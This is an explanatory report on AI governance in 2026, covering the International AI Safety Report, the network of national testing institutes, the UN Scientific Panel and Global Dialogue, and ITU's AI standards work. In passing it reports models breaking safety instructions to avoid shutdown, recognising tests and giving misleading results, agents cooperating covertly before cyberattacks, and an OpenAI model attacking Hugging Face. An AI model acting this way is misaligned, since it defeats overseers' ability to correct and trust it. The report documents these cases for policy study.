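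The decision had a limited effect on the report's contents. Researchers at Stanford, Harvard, MIT and Berkeley helped to write the 2026 edition, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed it. No Chinese company is among the reviewers, although Zhipu had reviewed the previous edition. The political loss is larger, because panel members are supposed to promote the findings in their own countries and nobody now has that job in Washington. The report was also one of the few assessments of frontier risks that the American and Chinese governments had both put their names to.

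Britain commissioned the report and provides most of its staff. The secretariat sits in the AI Security Institute, as PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* confirms, and Mila, Bengio's research institute in Quebec, provides the rest of the staff. The 2026 edition lists nine people at the British institute and five at Mila, compared with eight and two a year earlier. The British government does not appear to have published a separate budget for the report.

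### The testing institutes and their new names

The ten-member network of AI safety institutes that leaders backed in Seoul first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Most of the figures below are what governments announced when they set up the bodies, so current spending may differ.

| Member | Body | Founded | Money or staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | November 2023 | £100 million for the taskforce it grew out of |
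| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | November 2023 | $10 million in 2024 |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | About 23 staff |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | S$10 million a year |
| European Union | AI Office | May 2024 | Covers regulation as well as testing |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | At least 30 staff planned |
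| Canada | AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | C$50 million over five years |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security | January 2025 | No separate figure |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute | November 2025 | A$29.9 million over four years |
| Kenya | Not announced when it joined | | |

The American institute started with less than a tenth of the British taskforce's funding, although most of the leading developers are American. India announced an institute in January 2025 but is not a member of the network. China, where the strongest developers outside the United States are based, is not a member either.

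Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after the Paris summit. Observers took this as a sign that it would not work on subjects such as bias and free speech. In June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for an advocacy group, MacKenzie saw the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name.

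He was right about the testing, which continued, but the rest of the mandate has changed a good deal. In October 2026 the centre changed its name again, replacing "AI" with "Super Intelligence". It belongs to NIST, the American standards agency, whose *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out its tasks. These include evaluating "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. The last two tasks fit awkwardly with a network whose purpose is to agree on common methods with foreign governments.

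The network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in San Diego in December 2025. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, from the British technology ministry (DSIT), announced the new name and said that Britain had taken over as coordinator. The United States is still a member. NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* credits CAISI with founding the network in November 2024, although the name CAISI did not exist until seven months later.

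### What the institutes have tested together

The network has run joint exercises so that its members can compare methods. In a July 2025 exercise, they examined the problems of testing AI agents, especially for leaks of sensitive information and for cybersecurity. These exercises are mainly useful for showing where two laboratories would get different results from the same model.

Britain and the United States have gone further by testing particular models together, including at least one before its release. In July 2026 they examined Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published the findings in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used ExploitBench, a set of tasks from Carnegie Mellon University that measures how well a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier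 US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models and could not complete the hardest levels, but it beat the best previous Chinese open-weight model. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

That last result is worrying because Moonshot planned to release the weights within days, after which it could no longer control how people used the model. The two institutes could warn people about Kimi K3, but they had no authority over Moonshot.

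The American centre also tests Chinese models on its own. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as an OpenAI model from December 2025. On cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched an Anthropic model from February 2026. These assessments help show how far Chinese developers are behind, which fits the centre's instruction to track international competition. They also provide some outside scrutiny of Zhipu, which still had not published a safety framework.

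After the San Diego meeting, the network's members listed eight points of agreement and five open questions in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed, for example, that testers should define what they are measuring before they start, report their uncertainty, and consider how safeguards perform in different languages. They had not settled how much detail testers should publish when it could help someone misuse a model.

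The network, now known by the initials NAAIMES, followed with its first full guide in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for independent testers who use existing tests with automatic marking. It tells them to check the automatic marks against human judgement on a sample of answers. It also explains how to draw out a model's full ability, since a poor prompt can make a capable model look weak.

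The guide leaves out several kinds of test:

- attempts to break through a model's safeguards;
- tests of AI agents on long tasks;
- propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way;
- uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps a person compared with, say, an internet search.

The guide covers the easier part of the problem. It leaves out the uplift, propensity and agent tests needed to properly measure the dangers that ministers singled out in Seoul, which were help with weapons and escape from human oversight. It is a reasonable place for new testers to start, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) promises more work on agents. The United States has published its own draft on uplift studies and is taking comments until February 2027, according to NIST.

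### Who has acted on the findings

The International AI Safety Report's clearest influence on law is in California. Tanner and colleagues summarise a closed discussion in July 2026 on the state's Senate Bill 53, whose rules on reporting incidents draw partly on the report. Participants, who spoke anonymously, also said that the report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) appear in Chinese AI law. Shared categories are weaker evidence of influence than a rule that cites the report. Researchers also use the report, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes many of its proposals from it.

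The report has little power to bind even a government that welcomes it, as India's response shows. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote a foreword to the 2026 edition praising model evaluations, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" safety commitments. The declaration his government published later that month included none of these. Bengio had not expected a treaty from the New Delhi summit, but he said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* that summits help governments coordinate informally. He also thought that risk management was falling further behind the technology, which "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers".

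Companies have changed their behaviour in response to tests, but the institutes deserve only part of the credit. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to models in 2025 because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, but they do not attribute those decisions to the state institutes. The British institute has a stronger claim to credit for the vulnerabilities it found in unreleased models.

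The American government now intervenes more directly. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while it assessed the model's capabilities. OpenAI complied and released the model to the public on 9 July. Anthropic had already restricted two models at the government's request because of their cyber capabilities.

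CAISI, the American institute that came out of the Bletchley summit, may not be in charge of such decisions for long. In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having already signed them with Anthropic and OpenAI. A month later, President Trump signed an order that invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before a release. The order put the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA in the lead, and requires only that NIST be consulted. Tanner and colleagues found it unclear whether the order's process would use CAISI's tests at all. The White House then decided not to publish its framework for evaluating frontier models, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*. In October the administration was reportedly planning to move three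 CAISI officials to the White House. These changes may make American testing more influential, but other members of the network will find it harder to learn from.

### Could they survive without the summits?

The network of AI safety institutes could continue without the summits. Its members met in San Diego and Seoul alongside large AI research conferences, and national governments pay for the institutes. The EU's AI Office has the most secure position, because the AI Act gives it legal powers to request information from developers, evaluate their models and fine them.

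The report is more closely tied to the summits. Each full edition has come out shortly before one, which gives the writers a deadline and the findings an audience of ministers. The rules also call for a review of the panel's membership after every summit. But the two updates in 2025 were published without a summit. Britain would be harder to replace than the summits, since it runs the report's secretariat and in 2026 also coordinates the network. If a future British government lost interest, both institutions would need a new host, even if the summits continued.

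## How did the UN get its own AI forum, and what happened at its first session?

The UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote, created the UN's AI forum. This gives the forum a broader basis than the two institutions that came out of the summits, which depend on a few willing governments, above all Britain's. Governments did not negotiate a text at the forum's first session, in July 2026, and the resolution that created the forum had not asked them to.

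### From an advisory body to a resolution

In 2021 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for stronger global governance of new technologies. In 2023 he convened a High-Level Advisory Body on AI. Its final report in 2024 proposed an independent scientific body and a regular policy dialogue. Camelli and de Mooij (2026) trace this history in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a paper from New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

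Governments took up both ideas in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted on 22 September 2024 as an annex to a wider agreement, the Pact for the Future. The Compact, which is not a treaty, covers digital cooperation in general. On AI, it commits governments to "enhance international governance of AI for the benefit of humanity" (quoted in McNeil, 2026, *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It*). Governments also pledged to identify and reduce the risks of new technologies and to ensure human oversight of them. They decided to create a scientific panel and start a global dialogue, but left the details for later.

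Talks on those details began in New York in January 2025. The bloc of developing countries wanted governments to have some administrative guidance over the panel and a larger role in nominating its experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* reported that negotiators added an explicit exclusion of military AI in the third revision, on 24 June.

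The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records the reactions. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but had not given up its priorities, especially capacity-building. Denmark, speaking for the EU, welcomed the consensus and said the EU had consistently put the panel's scientific independence first. The United States demanded a recorded vote on a different resolution at the same meeting, but not on the AI one.

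### What the Dialogue can do

The resolution's full text is in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). It makes the Global Dialogue a place to discuss international cooperation and share lessons, and it lists seven subjects:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI;
- gaps in capacity, including computing power and skills in developing countries;
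- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical effects of AI;
- how well different countries' approaches to governing AI fit together;
- human rights;
- transparency, accountability and human oversight;
- open-source software, open data and open models.

The list is broad, but the Dialogue has little power. It meets for up to two days a year. Two Co-Chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary, which governments do not have to approve. Camelli and de Mooij describe the format as "non-negotiating". The Dialogue cannot make rules, inspect models or require companies to do anything. The resolution also excludes AI for military purposes from the work of both the Dialogue and the panel.

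The second session's Co-Chairs must also hold talks among governments to reach "common understandings" on the priorities for international AI governance. The first session did not have this task, so it is unfair to judge it by whether it produced an agreement.

The resolution places each session alongside an existing UN meeting, alternating between Geneva and New York. For 2026 the Assembly chose ITU's AI for Good Global Summit. It gave no reason, but money was probably a large part of the reason. The Assembly allocated no new regular budget for the Dialogue. Instead, it asked the Secretary-General to support the Dialogue from existing resources and asked donors to make voluntary contributions. ITU's event already brought thousands of people interested in AI to Geneva each July.

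### How the Assembly chose 40 experts

Members of the UN Scientific Panel serve in a personal capacity. Under the resolution, the Secretary-General runs an open call and recommends candidates for the Assembly to appoint. The list must balance regions and genders, exclude UN employees, and include no more than two people of the same nationality or from the same employer.

More than 2,600 people were candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The panel's 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. Their term runs from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. They elected Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, as co-chairs.

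The United States insisted on a vote, though the Assembly could have approved the list without one. Its representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* covers the debate.

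The vote was 117 to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, citing his links to a state-owned bank. About a week later, the United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which did not mention the UN.

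Some of the states in favour also had requests. China wanted the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Britain asked the panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

### What the panel found

The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) came out on 1 July, five days before the Dialogue. Ressa said the members had written it in about a month and a half. The UN's climate panel spends six to seven years on each cycle of reports, which gives outside scientists far more time to review drafts. But an AI report that took seven years would be useless, and Ressa said even her panel's figures, which run to May 2026, already felt old.

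| Subject | Main figures |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | The top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a mathematics test, it rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. |
| Use | Over a billion people use conversational AI every week. |
| Computing power | The United States has 75% of the capacity of the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, China 15% and everyone else 10%. |
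| Developers | American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13. Private companies and other private bodies produced 91% of the total. |
| Languages | People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers build and test AI for only a small fraction of them. |
| Jobs | Employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others. Danish data show almost no effect. |
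| Governance | 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI. |

The panel warns chiefly that safeguards are not keeping pace with AI capabilities. It found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes do not. In laboratory tests, models have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Some can also recognise a test and give misleading results. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, so the public largely depends on their goodwill.

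This leaves governments with what the panel calls an evidence dilemma. They need evidence before they act, but if they wait until it is clear, they may act too late.

The panel also went further than the New Delhi summit on access. It argued that a country can have access to AI and still have no say over how the technology works. A country without its own computing power, engineers and regulators depends on systems it cannot inspect or fully adapt. Access alone may not bring the benefits either. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease that diabetes can cause. The screening saved thousands from blindness because a network of clinics already existed to treat them.

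### Why the panel recommended nothing

The resolution requires the panel's reports to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Journalists tested that rule at the launch. The night before, the American government had let Anthropic restore two models it had ordered the company to withdraw. Gabriel Elizondo of Al Jazeera asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release.

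Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the panel's work, according to the United Nations transcript of the briefing. Ressa said this restraint made the report usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila". She added that the prescribing would happen in Geneva the following week, when the panel gave its findings to governments.

Governments in Geneva had no procedure for prescribing anything. The panel had left Elizondo's question to the Dialogue, which could discuss it but not settle it.

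The panel also separated evidence from advice less clearly than the co-chairs suggested. On languages, it wrote that "proactive investment is needed". It suggested that national AI safety institutes might help countries to build capacity, and that a Global Fund on AI proposed by Guterres might help to pay for development. These are, in effect, mild recommendations. The panel said less about who should control frontier models, the subject on which it would have been hardest to keep both the American and Chinese governments listening.

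### The challenge to the panel's independence

The day after the Dialogue ended, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published a critique of the report. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel had not shown how it stays independent of industry or governments. They do not oppose the idea of a panel, since Virginia Dignum sat on the advisory body that first proposed it.

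Their most concrete complaint is that the panel disclosed too little about its funding and its members' interests. The panel named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from technology) but gave no amounts or conditions. It published no declarations of the members' own interests. Tucker and colleagues stress that this is not evidence of improper influence. The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest when they are nominated and throughout their term, but it does not require the UN to publish these disclosures. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, notes that some members come from the private sector. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and the UN could easily do the same.

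The critics ask whether governments can filter the panel's text, as they can with the UN climate panel's summaries. The report's disclaimer partly answers this by stating that the panel "exercised full discretion" over the content. But the panel's secretariat sits in the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy aims. Tucker and colleagues want a firewall between the two.

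They also object that the panel smoothed over disagreements it had a mandate to document. Ressa's account supports them. She said that 40 scientists who have to agree "build toward the center", and that the report contains the minimum they all accept. Readers learn that no member necessarily endorses every point, but not which points the members disputed. The International AI Safety Report does have a way to record such objections. In February Britain had asked the UN panel to publish rules for handling disagreements among its members, but in July the critics still could not find any.

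Two other criticisms are weaker. Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel warns against companies testing themselves but relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. The panel has little alternative while developers control access to their models, though it could state how confident it is in each finding. The critics also think the report favours frontier AI and catastrophic risk over the harms of existing systems. This is a complaint about emphasis, since five of the report's seven subject areas include matters such as health, jobs, human rights, the environment or child safety.

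### What happened on 6 and 7 July

Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, co-chaired the first Dialogue. Their six months of consultations drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first.

Governments had reason to differ, since most of them have no frontier developer to supervise but do have schools, hospitals and companies that lack computing power. The ranking covers only people who chose to write in, so it can't be read as an opinion poll. Still, more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other group, according to *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026). That makes it harder to dismiss safety as a concern only of rich countries.

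The first day opened with speeches and an hour on the panel's report. Governments then had two hours for high-level statements, and companies, researchers and civil society had one. The programme, in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, put that afternoon's two thematic sessions at the same time, so a country with a single delegate had to choose between them. The two days covered four themes:

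1. the opportunities and wider effects of AI;
2. the divide between countries that have AI capacity and those that do not;
3. safe, secure and trustworthy AI;
4. human rights, transparency and human oversight.

At the opening, Guterres asked for much more than the Dialogue could deliver. He warned against letting AI "vibe-code" humanity's future, a term for having a model write software without checking it. He wanted all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030, and he repeated his call for controls on autonomous weapons, although military AI was outside the Dialogue's remit. A co-chair of the safety session recalled, in a United Nations transcript, that he had also called for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of verifying them. This proposal resembled the shared risk thresholds that ministers had hoped for in Seoul.

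Guterres's most specific proposal was an AI Child Safety Pledge. He said any future agreement had to protect children from manipulation and abuse, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, spoke about sexual deepfakes and cited reports that 96% of deepfakes target women and girls. Child safety was a promising choice because governments that disagree about almost everything else in AI want to be seen protecting children. The G7 leaders had called for a safer digital space for minors three weeks earlier. But the Dialogue had no way to adopt a pledge, so Guterres could only invite others to take it up.

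**The United States** took part, but sent an adviser rather than a minister. Katie Strickland of the White House science and technology office spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. She argued that companies often understand AI better than governments do and should be full partners in shaping standards, according to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*. Her speech was milder than the American attacks on the Dialogue in February, but she proposed no role for the UN. Aneja and Gupta write of the "absence of the United States", though only its political leaders were absent.

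**The EU** also sent Roberto Viola, who heads the European Commission's digital department. He argued that governments need reliable scientific evidence from an independent source, and said countries should not compete by lowering their standards.

Governments differed widely on human rights in their written statements. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), published on the law blog EJIL: Talk!, compared several of them. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI to be grounded in international human rights law. The statements from Türkiye, Japan, a group of states that promotes capacity-building, and the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom.

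The split was not simply between rich and poor countries, since Japan is a rich democracy. Uruguay had itself spoken for the Group of 77 in the Assembly in February. A bloc of more than 130 countries tends to leave out whatever its members cannot agree on, so its silence does not mean they all oppose rights language. But it suggests that a text acceptable to everyone would include little about human rights, as happened in New Delhi.

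### How many people came?

Published attendance figures range from 2,200 to more than 4,200. The Co-Chairs gave the lowest figure at a meeting straight after the Dialogue, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). Their later written summary gives a higher one, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, gives a third in *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

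| Source | People | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Co-Chairs, straight after the event (Global Network Initiative) | 2,200 | Over 100 |
| Co-Chairs' Summary (CADE) | More than 3,000 | 163 |
| Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung | Around 4,000 | More than 170 |
| EJIL: Talk! | More than 4,200 | Nearly 170 |

None of these sources explains why the figures differ, but they were probably counting different things. The lowest figure looks like an early estimate. The highest ones may include people who registered but did not come, and may count every participant's home country rather than official delegations. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* now gives 163 national delegations, which is the best figure for how many governments took part. All 193 member states were entitled to take part, but about 30 did not send a delegation, so the accounts that say all of them took part are wrong.

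### What the Co-Chairs concluded

López and Tammsaar published an 18-page summary on 8 September. They identified four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh it against the risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still determine which countries benefit, so they call for sustained investment.
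- Governments and others must consider human rights, and the protection of children in particular, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

Few would object to the first two. The third is bolder than it looks because many statements had left out human rights, but it is the Co-Chairs' reading of the discussion, and no government has signed it. Safety is not one of the four areas, although most non-governmental groups had ranked it first. The Co-Chairs acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", which are most of the issues governments would have to negotiate.

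### Was it worth holding?

Aneja and Gupta, of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, credit the Co-Chairs with bringing in countries and groups that such meetings usually overlook. But they argue that researchers and affected communities had documented most of the harms long before, and that action is missing. They also think the speakers discussed harms without naming the companies and governments responsible. They want mandatory disclosure and enforceable limits on what developers may do.

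Five coalitions of civil society groups made similar points in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They found that women and Indigenous peoples had too small a role in the discussions, and that other participants had few chances to engage directly with governments. They had asked the Co-Chairs to name uses of AI that governments should ban or suspend, but the four areas of convergence include no such list. Their examples were mass biometric surveillance and systems that significantly increase the threat from chemical or biological weapons.

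The session's defenders make modest claims for it. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), its achievement was to set up a process open to every country and test the format. The same openness makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum every country will accept. In the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, some participants saw the Dialogue as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to influence the direction of AI governance, while others found it abstract. Rebecca Finlay, who co-led the session on safety, was more impatient, arguing in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026) that the risks have already arrived and that the roadmap for dealing with them exists.

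If Finlay is right, more discussion of principles will add little, which is close to what the critics say. The best case for the Dialogue is the narrower one that it is fairer than the summits. A country that will never build a frontier model may not be invited to a summit, but it has a right to speak at the UN, and in 2026 it could draw on the same scientific report as everyone else. The Dialogue still gives it no more influence over the companies that build the models.

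According to a legal analysis on EJIL: Talk!, access to AI is the one theme on which the Dialogue could produce commitments, because it fits the UN's work on development and came up repeatedly. The vague promises of access made in New Delhi are a reason for caution.

### New York, and the doubt about what follows

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology for development. On 16 October 2026 the president of the General Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea to co-chair the Dialogue.

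Their job is harder than their predecessors', because they have to get governments to agree on the "common understandings". These will inform a September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The panel has begun publishing short thematic briefs and will present its next annual report in New York. Civil society groups have asked the Co-Chairs to hold regional consultations, help participants from the Global South get visas, and build closer links with the summit series.

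The main difficulty is getting the United States to agree. To get its agreement, the Co-Chairs may have to leave out international governance, as India did, even though that is the subject of the process. If they go ahead without it, the common understandings will lack the support of the country that has three-quarters of the computing power in the largest clusters. Guterres, who has championed the process from the start, leaves office at the end of 2026.

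It is also unclear whether there will be a third session. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise understood that the Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more, while the panel's members serve until February 2029. The resolution is ambiguous because it provides for the Dialogue to meet "annually", with no end date, but names a place only for 2026 and 2027. It also provides that the Assembly "may" decide at the 2027 review whether the terms of both bodies continue, without specifying what happens if the Assembly decides nothing. A government that wanted to end the Dialogue could argue that it needs a new decision to continue, and a supporter could answer that "annually" is enough.

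## What does the ITU do about AI, and how far does its mandate reach?

ITU writes technical standards for the use of AI in communications networks, trains officials and runs the AI for Good Global Summit. It cannot regulate AI models or the companies that build them. In 2022 its member states told it to work on AI "related to telecommunications/ICTs" (information and communication technologies), and governments disagree about how much that phrase covers. Before ITU's conference in Doha in November 2026, the United States proposed barring the agency from working on AI governance. The priorities ITU announced after Doha include AI standards and skills but not AI governance.

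### What ITU is

Governments founded the ITU in 1865 to coordinate telegraph signals across borders, and it joined the UN system in 1949, according to Alexander's *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* (2026). Its members now include 194 states and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations. One of its three branches coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits, another writes technical standards, and the third helps poorer countries get connected.

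The ITU's rules on radio are a treaty, so governments have to follow them, but it has no binding rules on AI. Its members set its mandate every four years at a Plenipotentiary Conference, and a Council of 48 states controls its budget between conferences.

In 2025 the ITU inventoried its work on AI and found more than 100 activities. The secretary-general's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), written for the Council, also counts over 470 "AI standards and related publications", including some still in development. Many are about running networks or handling media, such as managing 5G traffic with machine learning, predicting call quality or compressing images. Others are further from telecommunications, including a standard for assessing the environmental impact of AI systems and one for "embodied" AI, meaning AI in robots and other machines.

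ITU's other activities vary just as much. It maps where people live beyond the reach of mobile alerts, so that governments know who would miss a flood warning, and it has results for 33 countries. In Lesotho it is working with the UN's food agency on an AI service that advises small farmers. It also teaches a course on AI governance, in which participants draft five-year plans for governing AI in their own countries. The course was first held in Geneva in October 2025, with participants from 33 countries. ITU knows where the phone masts are, so it is well placed to do the mapping, but its authority to teach AI governance is less obvious.

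### How an ITU standard is made

ITU calls its standards Recommendations, and they go through four stages:

1. **Study group.** Members take a problem to a study group, a standing committee of engineers and officials from governments, companies and universities. For a new subject, ITU may first open a focus group, which non-members can join.
2. **Draft.** Members send in written proposals. An editor combines them into a draft, which the group revises over several meetings.
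3. **Approval.** Once the study group agrees that the text is ready, ITU circulates it. Most technical texts go out for four weeks, and ITU treats a text as approved if nobody sends a substantive comment. If the subject affects regulation or public policy, ITU consults governments first, and the study group can adopt the text only if no government at the meeting opposes it.
4. **Use.** ITU publishes the Recommendation. Like other technical standards, it is optional unless a law, licence or contract requires it.

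ITU's new project on AI agents is at its first stage. In July 2026 the agency announced a Focus Group on Agentic AI to develop ways of giving agents a trusted digital identity and keeping their behaviour accountable, according to ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026). If an agent asks a bank to make a payment, for example, the bank needs to know whose agent it is and whether that person authorised the payment.

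The focus group planned to meet in Paris in November 2026 and in Geneva in January 2027. It reports to Study Group 17, which handles security and is already developing standards for threats to agents and for managing agents' identities. The study group's chair, Arnaud Taddei, told ITU that they were "taking the time to get the foundations right".

Study Group 17 has to turn the focus group's findings into a draft and get members to approve it before they become a standard. A financial regulator could then require banks to check an agent's identity in the way the resulting Recommendation describes, or a bank could require it of its software suppliers. If neither does, the companies that build agents can ignore it. They may also have an American alternative, since the US government announced in New Delhi its own initiative on standards for agents. An identity standard would also do little to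 stop an agent that is breaking in, like the OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face.

The number of standards is therefore a poor measure of ITU's influence. Kim (2026), who held senior posts at ITU until 2025, argues in *전쟁과 AI 시대의 국제전기통신연합* ("ITU in an age of war and AI") that what matters is whether standards work together and whether anyone uses them. ITU has helped standards work together by building a shared database with ISO, IEC and IEEE of over 800 standards and technical publications on AI. Its report to the Council does not include figures on how widely companies or regulators use ITU's standards.

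### AI for Good, from 2017 to 2026

ITU started AI for Good in 2017 to find practical uses of AI for problems such as disease and hunger. It counts the July 2026 summit as the seventh. According to ITU (2025), more than 50 UN bodies support the event and the Swiss government co-convenes it. Between summits, ITU runs online talks almost daily and a networking platform with over 55,000 members.

The 2026 programme included a robotics contest for young people, a competition for start-ups, a film festival and an awards ceremony. The musician will.i.am took part as ITU's goodwill ambassador for AI skills.

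ITU reported over 12,000 participants from 177 countries across AI for Good and the WSIS Forum, an older UN conference on digital development held in the same week. The 2025 total of 11,000 also includes a second UN event. ITU's reports don't give a separate figure for AI for Good.

The 2025 summit set aside 10 July for what ITU called the AI Governance Dialogue, a year before the UN's similarly named Global Dialogue. Majed Al Mesmar, who heads the telecoms regulator of the United Arab Emirates, chaired it with Anne Bouverot, the French envoy who had helped to organise the Paris summit. Al Mesmar and Bouverot (2025), in *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement*, made ten points, known as the "Ten Pillars" although the statement does not use that name:

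1. Governments should move from declarations to practical measures.
2. Companies, researchers and civil society should help to write policy.
3. Transparency about models, data and decisions builds trust.
4. People on the wrong side of the digital divide should have a say in the technology and its rules.
5. Countries that lack skills, institutions or money need help.
6. AI policy should take account of energy, water and other resources.
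7. Governance should fit the field, such as health or farming, and involve the people who work in it.
8. Safe AI depends on technical standards, benchmarks and audits.
9. Computing power and large models need governance, including thorough risk assessments.
10. National policies should be compatible and able to adapt.

The ninth point, on risk assessments for large models, is the furthest from telecommunications. Companies had promised these assessments in Seoul, and Al Mesmar and Bouverot did not propose who should carry them out or check them. The statement is the two chairs' summary of a day's discussion, so no government committed itself to any of the ten points. The Global Dialogue, a governance discussion that ITU hosted in 2026, had a firmer basis because the General Assembly had created it. ITU and UNESCO coordinated the secretariat for its first session, according to ITU's *UN Global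 Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026).

### Is AI for Good a showcase?

Critics complain that companies and national delegations use AI for Good to promote themselves. Companies can exhibit their products to ministers at a UN event, and governments can do the same for their national industries.

Kim counts AI for Good among ITU's publicity projects, along with Giga, a scheme to connect every school to the internet. Kim argues that the more a project serves publicity, the more ITU should have to report to its Council on what the project costs, what it achieves and how it relates to the agency's core work.

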